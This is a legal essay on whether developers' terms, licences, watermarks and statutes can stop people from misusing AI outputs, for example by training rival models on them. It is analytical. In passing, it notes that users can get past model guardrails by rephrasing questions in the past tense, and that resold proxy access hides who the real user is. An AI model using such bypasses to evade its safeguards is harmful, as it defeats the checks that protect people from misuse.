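# Can restrictions on the downstream use of AI model outputs be enforced?

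## What the restrictions say and what enforcing them requires

An output-use restriction is a condition, set by a developer or by a law, on what people may do with text, images, code or anything else a generative AI model has produced. For example, a customer can own a piece of generated text and still have promised not to train a rival model on it or present it as human work. Most of these restrictions are in contracts and licences, and developers have cited them to governments as safeguards. When a US agency asked in 2024 how openly released models might affect fields such as health care and criminal justice, Meta pointed to the use policy for its Llama 2 model. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, give that answer as an example of developers' optimism about private enforcement, an optimism they do not share.

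### One output, from account to rival model

Suppose a teacher pays for ChatGPT and has it write two hundred worked solutions to algebra problems. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), she owns the text, as between herself and the company, but she may not use it "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI is in a strong position to enforce this restriction at this point, because it has her agreement to the terms, her account and payment details, and the prompts and answers on its servers.

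She then posts the solutions on a public forum. OpenAI's list of forbidden conduct does not prohibit posting, so long as she does not pretend that a human wrote the text, so she has kept her side of the contract. But OpenAI can no longer see who reads the solutions or what they do with them. A week later, a stranger building a general-purpose chatbot copies the forum page along with many others and trains on them all. He has never held an OpenAI account or agreed to its terms, so he has broken no promise to OpenAI.

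A competing model now exists that learned partly from OpenAI's output, which OpenAI wrote the clause to prevent, yet nobody has breached the clause. The legal obstacle is privity, the rule that a contract binds only its parties. Henderson and Lemley write that terms of use do not "run with" the output, a phrase from land law, where some obligations pass to whoever buys the plot.

Someone who trains on model-generated solutions that another person posted may not be bound by the restriction, even if they have an OpenAI account. OpenAI defines "Output" as what a user receives in response to that user's own input, so the posted solutions may not count as "Output" for the person training on them.

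Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The developer of the new model collects prompts, records the older model's answer to each, and adjusts the new model's parameters until it gives similar answers. This is cheap because the older model's developer has already paid for the hard part, getting a model to produce good answers. Stanford researchers gave an early demonstration in 2023 with Alpaca, which Henderson and Lemley recount was built from Meta's downloadable Llama weights and answers from ChatGPT. Alpaca was much smaller than ChatGPT, but its output resembled ChatGPT's.

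Distillation needs a large number of answers, and two hundred algebra solutions would make little difference to any model. A developer can get answers by querying the source model directly, which normally requires an account and therefore an agreement, or by collecting answers that other people have published, which requires neither. Distillation is unauthorised when the source model's developer forbids it in its terms, but it can happen without anyone breaching a contract, for example when a developer who never agreed to those terms trains on answers that others were allowed to publish.

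### The instruments and their wording

The basic tool for restricting the use of outputs from a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, is the terms of service. Individuals who use a chatbot and businesses that connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API) usually accept different versions. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for businesses again gives the customer ownership of the output and forbids its use for competing models, this time "except for a Permitted Exception". The customer also agrees not to let its end users do anything the customer may not do itself. This extends the restriction to people the customer deals with, but no further.

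Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) are worded more broadly. Google "won't claim ownership" of generated content, yet it forbids "using AI-generated content from our services to develop machine learning models", whether or not the models compete with Google's. The wording also doesn't limit the ban to content that the user generated personally. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), written for software developers, had a narrower ban, on competing models, but made customers responsible both for what they did with the output and for what other people did after receiving it from them. If the algebra teacher had worked under that rule, Google could have tried to hold her responsible for the stranger's conduct, but the stranger would still have had no obligation to Google.

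An acceptable-use policy is the list of forbidden uses that a developer's terms or licence incorporates. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers weapons, phishing, fake reviews and non-consensual intimate imagery, among many other uses. Under platform abuse, Anthropic also forbids users to "use outputs to train an AI model" without its authorisation, or to resell or proxy access to its model, Claude, by unauthorised means. The second ban concerns proxy services, which resell access through accounts they control and so hide who the real user is.

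Anthropic's documents do not all set the same limits on training. The *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern API customers and incorporate the usage policy, assign outputs to the customer on condition that the customer complies with the terms. Their clause on rivals restricts access by forbidding customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train sentiment classifiers, summarisers and search tools on outputs, but not general-purpose chatbots. It also forbids "using Outputs as training targets for models". Someone who has Claude label ten thousand product reviews as positive or negative, and then trains a small classifier on those labels, seems to be doing something the page both allows and forbids.

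Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without an account with the developer or access to its servers, so the developer has to rely on a licence that accompanies the files. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), people accept the terms by clicking a button or by using or distributing the model. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the agreement, which incorporates Meta's acceptable-use policy. The agreement gives licensees ownership of modified versions but does not address who owns the outputs.

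According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred people from using outputs to train other AI models, but Meta has allowed this with attribution from Llama 3.1 onwards. A developer who trains a model on Llama 4's outputs must put "Llama" at the beginning of the model's name if they distribute it, but not if they keep it private.

Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, permit people to use and usually to share a model but forbid listed uses. Each prohibition is called a behavioural-use clause. OpenRAIL is the variant that also allows free redistribution and commercial use. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, written with the image generator Stable Diffusion in mind, bans use "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation" (quoted in Henderson and Lemley). McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses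 and Their Adoption*, sorted 77 clauses from seven responsible AI licences into 22 kinds. Nearly all the licences had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Nearly all the clauses were flat prohibitions, though some had caveats.

Unlike ordinary terms of service, these licences have a flow-down clause, which obliges anyone who passes a model on to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. The *FAQ* of the RAIL Initiative, the group that promotes the licences, gives the example of a company that fine-tunes an OpenRAIL model (trains it further) to run a commercial chatbot. The fine-tuned version counts as a derivative, so when the company licenses it to customers, its contract must repeat the original restrictions. Each recipient has to remember to do this for the next. The restrictions pass along with the model, but a picture made with an OpenRAIL image generator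 is an ordinary image file with no licence attached.

Watermarks and provenance metadata do travel with the output, at least at first. A watermark is a statistical or visual pattern in the output that a detector can find. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. The main standard is C2PA, whose public name is Content Credentials. Both give someone who later encounters the output some chance of learning where it came from, but neither forbids any use of it. They also suit some material better than others. For example, once someone pastes the teacher's algebra solutions into a forum, there is no file to carry the metadata.

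Under California's AI Transparency Act, as Henderson and Lemley describe it, providers must put a hidden disclosure into generated content and must require licensees by contract to keep the disclosure function working. A provider who learns that a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

### Model or output, business or public

The restrictions in all these documents differ in two ways that drafters often conflate: whether they apply to use of the model or use of its outputs, and whether they protect the developer's business or other people.

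| | Protects the developer's business | Protects third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts use of the model | Anthropic: no access to the service to build a competing product | Anthropic: no creating non-consensual intimate imagery |
| Restricts use of the output | Google: no generated content in the development of machine learning models | OpenAI: no use of output about a person to decide on that person's credit, housing or job |

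A developer can monitor misuse of a hosted model because it happens on the developer's servers, but misuse of an output happens later and elsewhere. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. No filter can separate the two when the model writes them, because they differ only in what the sender does next. The delay also makes the wording of a restriction important. A customer who uses Claude to write marketing copy and decides a year later to train a rival model on it did not obviously "access the Services" for that purpose, so Anthropic would need to rely on the sentence in its usage policy that names outputs directly.

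Whether a restriction protects the developer's business or the public determines who has a reason to act. A developer is injured when a rival distils its model, so it has a reason to enforce its own terms. But when a user makes a sexual image of a real person, the harm falls on that person, who has no contract with anyone involved. Google states that its terms create no legal rights for other people or organisations, so the person in the picture cannot sue under them and has to rely on Google to act or on some other law.

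Bans on distillation are hard to classify because developers defend them on both safety and commercial grounds. Anthropic argues that a model trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's safety controls and that Anthropic cannot monitor how people use it. It also objects to customers using its investment to build direct competitors. The list of permitted uses fits the commercial reason better, because Anthropic allows customers to train a summariser on Claude's outputs, even though it lacks Claude's safety controls just as a chatbot would. But a summariser can do less damage than an open-ended text generator, so the safety argument is not a pretext.

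### What enforcement needs

A restriction on outputs has force only if four conditions hold: the rule binds the person who misuses the output, someone who can enforce it notices the breach, the enforcer can trace the breach to a particular person or company, and a remedy follows. If any of these is missing, compliance depends on goodwill.

The teacher's solutions failed on the first count. Contracts bind only the people who accept them, and flow-down clauses are meant to bind each new recipient in turn. Property rights would also bind people who never accepted any terms, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers own any in their models' outputs. Whether courts would uphold the contracts even against people who signed them is a separate question. A statute applies without anyone's agreement, and Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures than companies decide which uses of AI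 to forbid. A law on sexual images of real people, for example, would cover people who never accepted a developer's terms as well as subscribers, but it would not by itself help anyone find those who broke it.

How much misuse a developer notices depends on where the model runs. Anthropic has a team that monitors use of its hosted models, and a burst of similar prompts from linked accounts can suggest distillation while it is still under way. The drawback is that monitoring means looking through material that customers may regard as confidential. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor use this way and must find misuse from the outside, as a journalist or a victim would.

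An enforcer can detect a breach without knowing who committed it. A fake photograph, for example, may be obviously synthetic but give no clue to who made it. A watermark can link the photograph to a model or company, but it cannot identify the account if every customer gets the same mark. Even identifying the account will not reveal who made the photograph if the account belongs to a proxy service. For distillation, the evidence has to come from the suspect model itself, as a training trace, which is a measurable sign that its developer trained it on another model's outputs. The trace would not show whether the developer queried the source model in breach of its terms or copied the text from a public page.

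The remedies in the documents mostly concern access. Anthropic may warn a user, slow the service down, or suspend or end it. OpenAI may close accounts, sends most disputes with individual users to arbitration, and may ask a court to order someone to stop abusing the service. Meta can terminate a Llama licence, after which the licensee must delete the model, but the files are on the licensee's machines and Meta cannot disable them remotely. The RAIL Initiative advises licensors to begin with a friendly message, then ask the hosting platform to take the offending model down, and treat court as the exception. Closing an account stops further extraction but does not recover text the user has already downloaded.

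Damages look limited under the standard contracts. Anthropic and its API customers agree to exclude lost profits and to cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for indemnities against third-party claims. Read literally, this means a customer that spent $200,000 on Claude in that period and used the answers to train a competitor would owe Anthropic at most $200,000 in damages, though Anthropic could still ask a court to order the customer to stop. OpenAI's business agreement protects it better, because it allows claims for indirect losses when a customer breaks the use restrictions. Its twelve-month cap also does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which would probably cover most deliberate distillation.

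Several kinds of evidence bear on whether these four conditions hold, each with its own limits. Legal analysis can establish which doctrines a judge would have to apply and how courts treated similar contracts, but it is a forecast until a court rules on an actual output. Records of cases and incidents show real outcomes, but the sample is skewed because it includes only breaches that somebody noticed and chose to pursue. Researchers who scan public repositories can count how often a licence's restrictions reappear on the next copy of a model, across very large numbers of copies, but not whether anyone obeyed them. Only providers can see what happens inside their accounts, so their reports are the only evidence on some questions, although they choose what to publish and have a commercial interest in how readers interpret it. Controlled experiments are better at isolating causes. A researcher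 who knows which texts carry a watermark can measure how many marks survive a paraphrase, and also the false positive rate, the share of unmarked or innocent items that a detector wrongly flags, though only for the attacks the researcher thought to try. Auditors can upload marked files to live platforms and record what a viewer sees, but their findings cover only those platforms and files at that time, and the platforms' behaviour may change with the next software update.

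## Would a court uphold these terms?

Henderson and Lemley think a court might well refuse to uphold these terms. In their 2025 Indiana Law Journal article, they argue that developers probably own no copyright in their models' outputs or weights (the trained parameters), which leaves them little to license. Developers can still bring claims for breach of contract, but only against people who agreed to the terms, and federal copyright law may bar even those claims. The laws against hacking and against breaking digital locks help very little. Clauses that forbid competition are the least likely to be upheld.

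Any answer to this question is a prediction. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had asked a court for damages or an injunction over its use restrictions, so they reason from disputes about phone listings, song lyrics and scraped websites. Courts have since decided more such cases, and the 2026 ruling closest to the question is more favorable to contracts than their article suggests.

### Copyright in outputs and weights

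If the outputs were copyrighted, copyright would bind even the stranger who copied the teacher's algebra solutions from a forum. But US copyright requires a human author, and in 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. When someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and words.

The Office kept this position in its January 2025 report on copyrightability. It concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result, but that people can own what they recognisably contribute, for example by editing or arranging the output. Two months later, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington refused copyright for a picture because the applicant, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, had named his machine as its only author.

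The *Thaler* court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute for AI output to be copyrightable. The answer hardly matters to a developer, because any human contribution comes from the customer. Developers' terms also assign any rights in the outputs to the customer. Anthropic's assignment depends on compliance, so in principle Anthropic could keep any copyright in the outputs of a customer who breaks the rules. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, agrees that copyright does not help developers here, and adds that it should not, since it would give them control over text they did not write.

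The argument that copyright doesn't protect weights is less secure. Henderson and Lemley extend the Copyright Office's reasoning by analogy, since engineers choose the data and the training method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. They also point out that copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and that weights are close to a pure procedure. One objection is that anyone who copies a model copies the entire file, and courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program, even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something programmers wrote by hand. That seems right, but the Office's guidance was about outputs, and a judge could give more credit to the engineers' choices.

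Developers have some fallback arguments for copyright in the weights. They could call the weights a compilation of the training data, but they don't own most of the data, and gathering everything available on the internet is not a creative selection. They could argue that the weights contain memorised copies of works they do own, but authors suing AI companies make much the same argument, and no developer wants to help them. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but that software is simple, and a user can run the same weights with someone else's software.

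*Shadow Derivatives*, an essay on the Texas Law Review's site, describes copyright's exclusion of functional systems as a policy choice made to preserve competition. If so, a developer who uses a contract to get copyright-like protection for such a system is seeking what the law deliberately withheld, and some judges treat that as a reason not to enforce the contract.

The loss of copyright hurts open-weight developers most. A copyright licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case about free software for model railways, a federal appeals court held that someone who ignored the conditions of an open-source licence could be liable for infringement, whether or not they had promised anything. This is why open-source licences can be enforced against people who have no agreement with the developer. Without copyright in the weights,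 a responsible AI licence can be enforced only as a contract, and its flow-down clause does not bind a recipient who never agreed to it.

### Is there a contract, and with whom?

American courts don't require much for an online contract to be binding. A site usually needs to give reasonable notice of its terms through a conspicuous link, and making users tick a box is safer still. Anthropic requires new Claude users to accept its terms.

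xAI managed to miss the bar in August 2026. A user of its chatbot Grok sued the company for disclosing private information, and xAI tried to move the case to Texas under its terms of service. In *Skaggs v. X.ai*, a federal judge in California found that the user had never agreed to those terms. As Goldman recounts in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, the notice on the sign-up page sat below a line for people who already had accounts, where a new user would have stopped reading. The link was white and the text around it light grey. Goldman, who writes a blog on internet law, says the fixes would be trivially easy. Still, a better sign-up page does nothing about people who joined through the old one.

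He also reports a ruling from the same week that could be a problem even for companies with much better sign-up pages. In *Trimble v. Entrata*, the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause because the company could change its terms at any time without notice, which made its promise illusory under Maryland law. The case was about arbitration of rent-payment fees, and a court might not apply the same reasoning to a use restriction. But AI developers revise their terms often, and those who give real notice of changes are in a better position.

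Some people get a model or its outputs without seeing any terms. Henderson and Lemley found a page that let visitors use a Stable Diffusion model and displayed no terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge ruled that Meta's terms did not cover a company that scraped public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. If a developer offers its chatbot to people without accounts, its terms may not cover them either.

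The terms may also not bind people who never agreed to them, because a contract generally binds only its parties, a rule known as privity. Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions against later owners of an object or a copy of a program. Henderson and Lemley see nothing comparable for outputs, because the developer disclaims ownership of the text and does not attach a contract to it. They think a developer might have a claim against a customer who conspired with an outsider to break the terms. Even that is doubtful where the terms allow sharing, since a customer who runs queries for a rival and hands over the answers may not have broken them. Anthropic's ban on unauthorised resale addresses part of this problem, but it gives Anthropic a claim against the reseller, not the rival.

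A developer with a valid contract and an obvious breach still has to show harm. When X Corp. sued the data-collection company Bright Data for scraping posts, Judge William Alsup noted that in California a party cannot sue over a breach of contract that caused no damage, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*. A developer whose model's outputs were used to train a competing model could point to lost customers, but it would have to prove that the training caused the loss. Even then, Anthropic's standard commercial terms exclude lost profits.

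### When copyright law displaces the contract

If OpenAI sued a customer who clicked "agree" on its terms and then trained a rival chatbot on the answers, the customer's best defence would probably be that federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, the contract claim. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts a state-law claim, such as breach of contract, if the material is of a kind that copyright covers, such as writing or pictures, and the right the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies. To judge equivalence, courts usually look for an "extra element" that makes the claim different in kind from an infringement claim.

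Most courts read the Copyright Act's preemption section to cover whole categories of material, including items within them that copyright doesn't protect. Otherwise, a company could use state law to lock up facts and ideas that Congress meant to leave free. On this reading, OpenAI doesn't automatically avoid preemption because nobody owns a copyright in the answers. Henderson and Lemley concede that no court had yet applied this reading to machine-written text, and that the Eleventh Circuit once let a claim over unprotected ideas go ahead, though they call that decision an outlier.

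The federal appeals courts disagree about the extra element. The leading case for enforcing contracts is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold a telephone directory database under a licence that prohibited commercial use, and a customer put the listings into his own commercial product. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, enforced the licence. As the law firm Perkins Coie summarises it, the court reasoned that copyright is a property right against the whole world, while a contract binds only its parties. If that is correct, the privity rule that stops a developer from suing strangers also keeps copyright law from overriding its contract with the customer.

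The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a much narrower view in *Genius v. Google* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It alleged that LyricFind copied its transcriptions and licensed them to Google, which displayed them in search results and drew visitors away from Genius. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. It lost because the court considered a right to stop people from copying text equivalent to copyright.

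Henderson and Lemley regard this as almost exactly the situation in distillation. In both, a company without copyright in some text uses its website terms to stop a competitor from exploiting it. The situations are very similar, but Google redisplayed the lyrics word for word, while a distiller trains on the answers and may never show one to anybody. A developer could argue that its clause restricts use, not copying. The counterargument is that training involves making copies, and that the clause in *ProCD* was also about use.

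Rub (2023), in *Copyright and Copying Rights*, argues that the Second Circuit got this wrong, and that its view fits neither the text nor the history of the Copyright Act. His essay predates Henderson and Lemley's article but directly challenges the cases they rely on most. Rub (2017) had already defended the coexistence of contracts and copyright in *Copyright Survives*, which recounts how scholars spent the two decades after *ProCD* predicting that private contracts would replace copyright law. By his count in that article, courts in the Fifth, Seventh, Ninth, Eleventh and Federal Circuits do not let copyright law displace contracts. Henderson and Lemley put the Second and Sixth Circuits on the other side, and "perhaps" the Ninth.

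The Ninth Circuit matters most because it covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The strongest authority against the developers there is a trial judge's ruling, *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) notes that Judge Alsup took a broader approach than the usual test, which looks for an extra element that a copyright claim lacks. He applied conflict preemption, which bars enforcement of a contract if it would obstruct the purposes of copyright law.

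Alsup thought it would. X held only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, yet was trying to exclude other people from them as an owner would. Its terms would have overridden fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission. They would also have restricted the use of material such as usernames and like counts, which copyright leaves to everyone. Each objection applies to a ban on training with outputs that the developer says it does not own. Rub rejects *Genius* but defended this decision, which reaches a similar result on different grounds, in a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*. He noted, though, that many Ninth Circuit cases had refused to let section 301 displace contract claims.

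Developers have some answers to Alsup. He said his concern was with standard terms that a company imposes on hundreds of millions of people, not contracts negotiated between sophisticated parties, so a negotiated agreement with a large business customer should be safer than a chatbot's sign-up terms. The fair-use objection may also have weakened. Law360's *Mealey's Copyright* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit rejected a fair-use defence from a legal research company that had used a competitor's copyrighted material. If copying to compete is often not fair use, a contract that forbids it takes less away from the public. This helps developers only a little, because the material in that case was copyrighted and model outputs generally are not.

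In March 2026 another federal judge in California, Trina Thompson, reached the opposite conclusion from Alsup. Reddit had sued Anthropic in state court for scraping users' posts to train Claude, and Anthropic had moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. Thompson returned it to state court. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), she found that Reddit's user agreement restricted methods of access and protected its technical infrastructure, which copyright does not do. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) reports that she also treated the agreement's limit on scraping for commercial use as different in kind from a copyright.

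Anthropic was therefore arguing that copyright law preempts a type of contract that it relies on against its own customers. Henderson and Lemley predicted that developers who scrape the web would face this conflict, because broad preemption helps them when they are sued but hurts them when they try to enforce their own terms.

The Reddit ruling is good news for developers but a fairly weak precedent. Anthropic had to prove that the case belonged in federal court, and judges resolve any doubt about that in favour of the state court, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. The order settled which court would hear the case, and its statements about the facts rest on allegations that Anthropic had not yet answered. Three months earlier, in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, another court had dismissed a publisher's claim of unjust enrichment,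 which means profiting unfairly at someone else's expense. Sookman (2025) explains that courts generally find such claims equivalent to copyright claims. Reddit's unjust enrichment claim survived because Reddit also accused Anthropic of bypassing technical safeguards.

The cases suggest that a developer should base its claim on how the defendant got the outputs and say as little as possible about how the defendant used them. OpenAI's terms forbid automated extraction as well as using outputs to build competing models, and the ban on extraction looks much more like Reddit's agreement. But that approach won't work against a customer who collected answers in the ordinary way and trained on them a year later.

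### Hacking, digital locks and trade secrets

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US statute against hacking, and companies can sue under it. For years some courts treated a breach of a website's terms as unauthorised access. The Supreme Court largely ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his motive was irrelevant. By the same logic, a customer who pays for Claude and trains a rival model on its answers is not hacking, though they may be breaching the terms.

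Sokhansanj agrees, but thinks the Act could still cover people who gain access by deception. When a developer closes an account for suspected distillation and the user returns under a false name or through a proxy, the developer's complaint is about access rather than use. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. An older Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, supports his argument better, because the defendant kept connecting to Facebook after the company told it to stop and tried to block it.

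This is the best argument against Henderson and Lemley's pessimism about the statute, and it fits the large campaigns that providers have reported, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts. It is weaker for a first account opened under an invented name. In *Cuomo*, the defendants used real people's credentials to reach records about those people. A distiller using an invented name gets the same answers as any paying customer, so a court might see only a breach of a rule requiring honest registration.

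In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sought to stop Perplexity's shopping agent from using customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that Amazon was unlikely to succeed, because the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the ruling depended heavily on the technical arrangement, in which Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the customer's machine and never communicated directly with Amazon's computers. A company that buys answers from a proxy service could try a similar defence and argue that the reseller did the accessing. The reseller could not use this defence, because its own servers connect to the developer's. The court left contract and tort claims open.

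A company suing under the Act must also show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. *Van Buren* described the relevant losses as technological harms, such as corrupted files. The cost of investigating fraudulent accounts would probably count, but business lost to a cheaper competitor probably would not. The Act also does not cover the misuse of lawfully obtained outputs.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. Developers might want to apply it to users who get around a model's safety training through prompting. Henderson and Lemley consider this a stretch, partly because guardrails usually don't protect a copyrighted work, and partly because a guardrail is a weak technical measure if users can get past it by rephrasing a question in the past tense. The Copyright Office took a similar view in 2024. The Act may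 be more useful to websites that host human writing. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a Manhattan judge let most of Reddit's case against the scraping company SerpApi go ahead in 2026, and that Reddit had relied heavily on the circumvention rules.

Another part of the DMCA prohibits removing copyright information from a work, but it may not help a developer whose terms forbid stripping marks from outputs. The person who removes the information must know, or have reason to know, that doing so will assist or conceal infringement, and there can be no infringement if the output has no copyright. Programmers have had trouble with this part of the Act even for code they wrote themselves. IP Update reports that in September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims that AI coding tools had removed such information from their work.

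Trade-secret law protects information that a business takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The most useful precedent for developers is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife let the public request life insurance quotes one at a time, and it accused its competitors of scraping them in bulk. The Eleventh Circuit allowed the trade-secret claim to proceed, reasoning that the public availability of each quote did not automatically make it proper to take so much of the collection. A developer could similarly argue that, although anyone may ask its model a question, someone who asks millions of questions through disguised accounts obtains much of what the developer was keeping secret.

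Sokhansanj doesn't think the analogy holds. Compulife had a proprietary database behind its quotes, and its case also involved copied software code, whereas a distiller receives the same kind of answers the developer sells to everyone. He would take the claim more seriously if distillers were obtaining hidden reasoning or the model's probabilities for each word. Trade-secret law also expressly permits reverse engineering, which means examining a product to work out how it functions. It is unclear whether distillation counts as reverse engineering, but a contract that forbids it may again face preemption.

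### Clauses against competitors and clauses against harm

Henderson and Lemley object most strongly to clauses that forbid customers from building competing models. These clauses come closest to creating a private copyright, and they also raise competition law issues. A company can normally choose its customers, but courts are more suspicious when it agrees to deal only with people who promise not to compete. In 2024 a judge allowed a lawsuit to continue against LinkedIn, which was accused of giving better access to its data to firms that signed non-compete agreements. If a developer did own a copyright and sued a customer for infringing it, the customer could also plead copyright misuse. That defence defeated a software company in 1990 because its licence barred customers from building competing software for 99 years.

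Competition law alone probably won't invalidate these clauses. The data-analytics company hiQ lost its antitrust claims against LinkedIn in 2020. A customer who challenges a developer's terms would normally have to show that the developer has market power, which is difficult while several companies sell comparable models. California generally doesn't enforce non-compete agreements against employees, but since 2020 its courts have judged restraints between businesses by their actual effect on competition. The customer has a stronger argument that the terms are unfair. Developers train on other people's writing and call it fair use, then forbid others to learn from their models' outputs. Henderson and Lemley expect judges to notice this inconsistency.

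Clauses against harmful uses, like those in responsible AI licences, have better prospects. A ban on impersonating real people protects their privacy and reputation, which copyright does not, so a judge could easily find the extra element. Alsup himself said that copyright law should leave state privacy laws alone. A licence can also forbid some things that an American legislature can't, such as hateful speech that the First Amendment protects. Anyone who clicked to accept a ban on impersonation and then used the model to impersonate a real person would have few sympathetic arguments.

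Henderson and Lemley accept much of this for narrow clauses that have little to do with copying. Their example is a disinformation campaign that runs social media posts through ChatGPT and damages OpenAI's reputation when the press finds out. OpenAI could say that it objects to the deception and doesn't care about the copying. They are less hopeful about clauses that are vague or merely restate copyright, such as Midjourney's former threat to collect money from users whose infringement cost it money. They also suspect that companies will enforce their bans on competition long before they enforce the clauses that protect other people.

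### The UK and the EU

British law allows ownership more readily. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a work that a computer generates without a human author can have copyright for 50 years, and the author is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. That could be the user who wrote the prompt or the developer who built the model. If it were the developer, Anthropic's conditional assignment might then matter. But courts have rarely applied the provision, it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a work be original, and in December 2024 the government began consulting on options that included abolishing it.

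EU copyright law requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, so purely machine-made text probably has no protection. The EU has a separate right for people who invest substantially in a database, and the UK kept a version of it after Brexit. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice decided, in a case about horse-racing data, that only money spent on obtaining, checking or presenting existing data counts towards this right, not money spent on creating data. A developer's spending on generating answers therefore doesn't seem to count.

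European law, though, favours the developer on preemption. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had taken flight data from Ryanair's website in breach of its terms. The Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the database right protected the data, the EU's database rules did not stop Ryanair from restricting its use by contract. Under *Ryanair*, a company is freer to set its own terms when nobody owns the material, subject to national law, whereas an American judge may refuse to enforce a contract for that reason.

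National and EU controls on standard terms are the main limit on enforcing these restrictions. Consumers in the UK and the EU can escape a term they did not negotiate if it creates a significant and unfair imbalance, but few consumers train competing models. German courts also review standard terms between businesses. Since September 2025, under the EU's Data Act, unfair terms about data access and use are not binding when one business imposes them on another. A start-up could try to use the Act to challenge a ban on training with a model's outputs, but a court would have to accept that those outputs are "data" under the Act.

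Neither system solves the problem of enforcing the terms against someone who never agreed to them. English law lets third parties enforce a contract made for their benefit, unless the contracting parties exclude this, but it does not let a contract impose duties on a third party.

### Which claim against which defendant

The table gives predictions of how the US legal authorities would apply to three kinds of restriction. In it, "account holder" means someone who validly accepted the terms.

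| Restriction | Account holder | Reseller | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of competing models | **Claim:** breach of contract. **Weakness:** preemption in some courts, and damages that are hard to prove or capped. | **Claim:** breach of the resale ban, with a CFAA claim if it evaded a block. **Weakness:** the developer has to identify the reseller, and false names alone may not be enough. | **Claim:** inducing a breach, if the stranger knowingly got a customer to break the terms. **Weakness:** no claim against someone who copied from a public page. |
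| No deception or sexual images of real people | **Claim:** breach of contract, with a lower risk of preemption. **Weakness:** the victim suffers most of the harm, so the developer has little loss to claim. | **Claim:** breach of the resale ban. **Weakness:** the reseller may know nothing about the image or the deception. | **Claim:** the victim's own claim under privacy, publicity or defamation law. **Weakness:** the victim has to find the culprit, and the developer usually has no claim. |
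| No removal of marks | **Claim:** breach of contract, if the terms forbid removal. **Weakness:** little provable loss. | **Claim:** breach of contract, if the reseller accepted the same terms. **Weakness:** the developer must show who removed the mark. | **Claim:** a DMCA claim by a person who owns copyright in the work. **Weakness:** purely machine-made output has no copyright to infringe. |

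## What has happened when breaches came to light

Court news up to 5 December 2026 contains no case in which an AI developer won damages or an injunction against a user for breaking its terms on outputs. Henderson and Lemley found none in 2024 either, when developers had only suspended accounts. Since then xAI has sued a user under its terms of service, but no ruling has been reported yet.

Governments and one company that sued over stolen access have had more success, mostly under laws that apply regardless of the developer's terms. These are the main cases.

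| Case | Term broken | How it came to light | Who acted, under what law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok user accused of making sexual images (2026) | xAI's bans on sexualising real people and children | Unclear; police arrested him five months before xAI sued | xAI, for breach of contract | No reported ruling |
| Resold access to Microsoft's image service (2024) | Microsoft's rules against sexual and abusive content | Microsoft noticed strangers using its customers' keys | Microsoft, mainly under hacking and racketeering law | Site seized, preliminary injunction |
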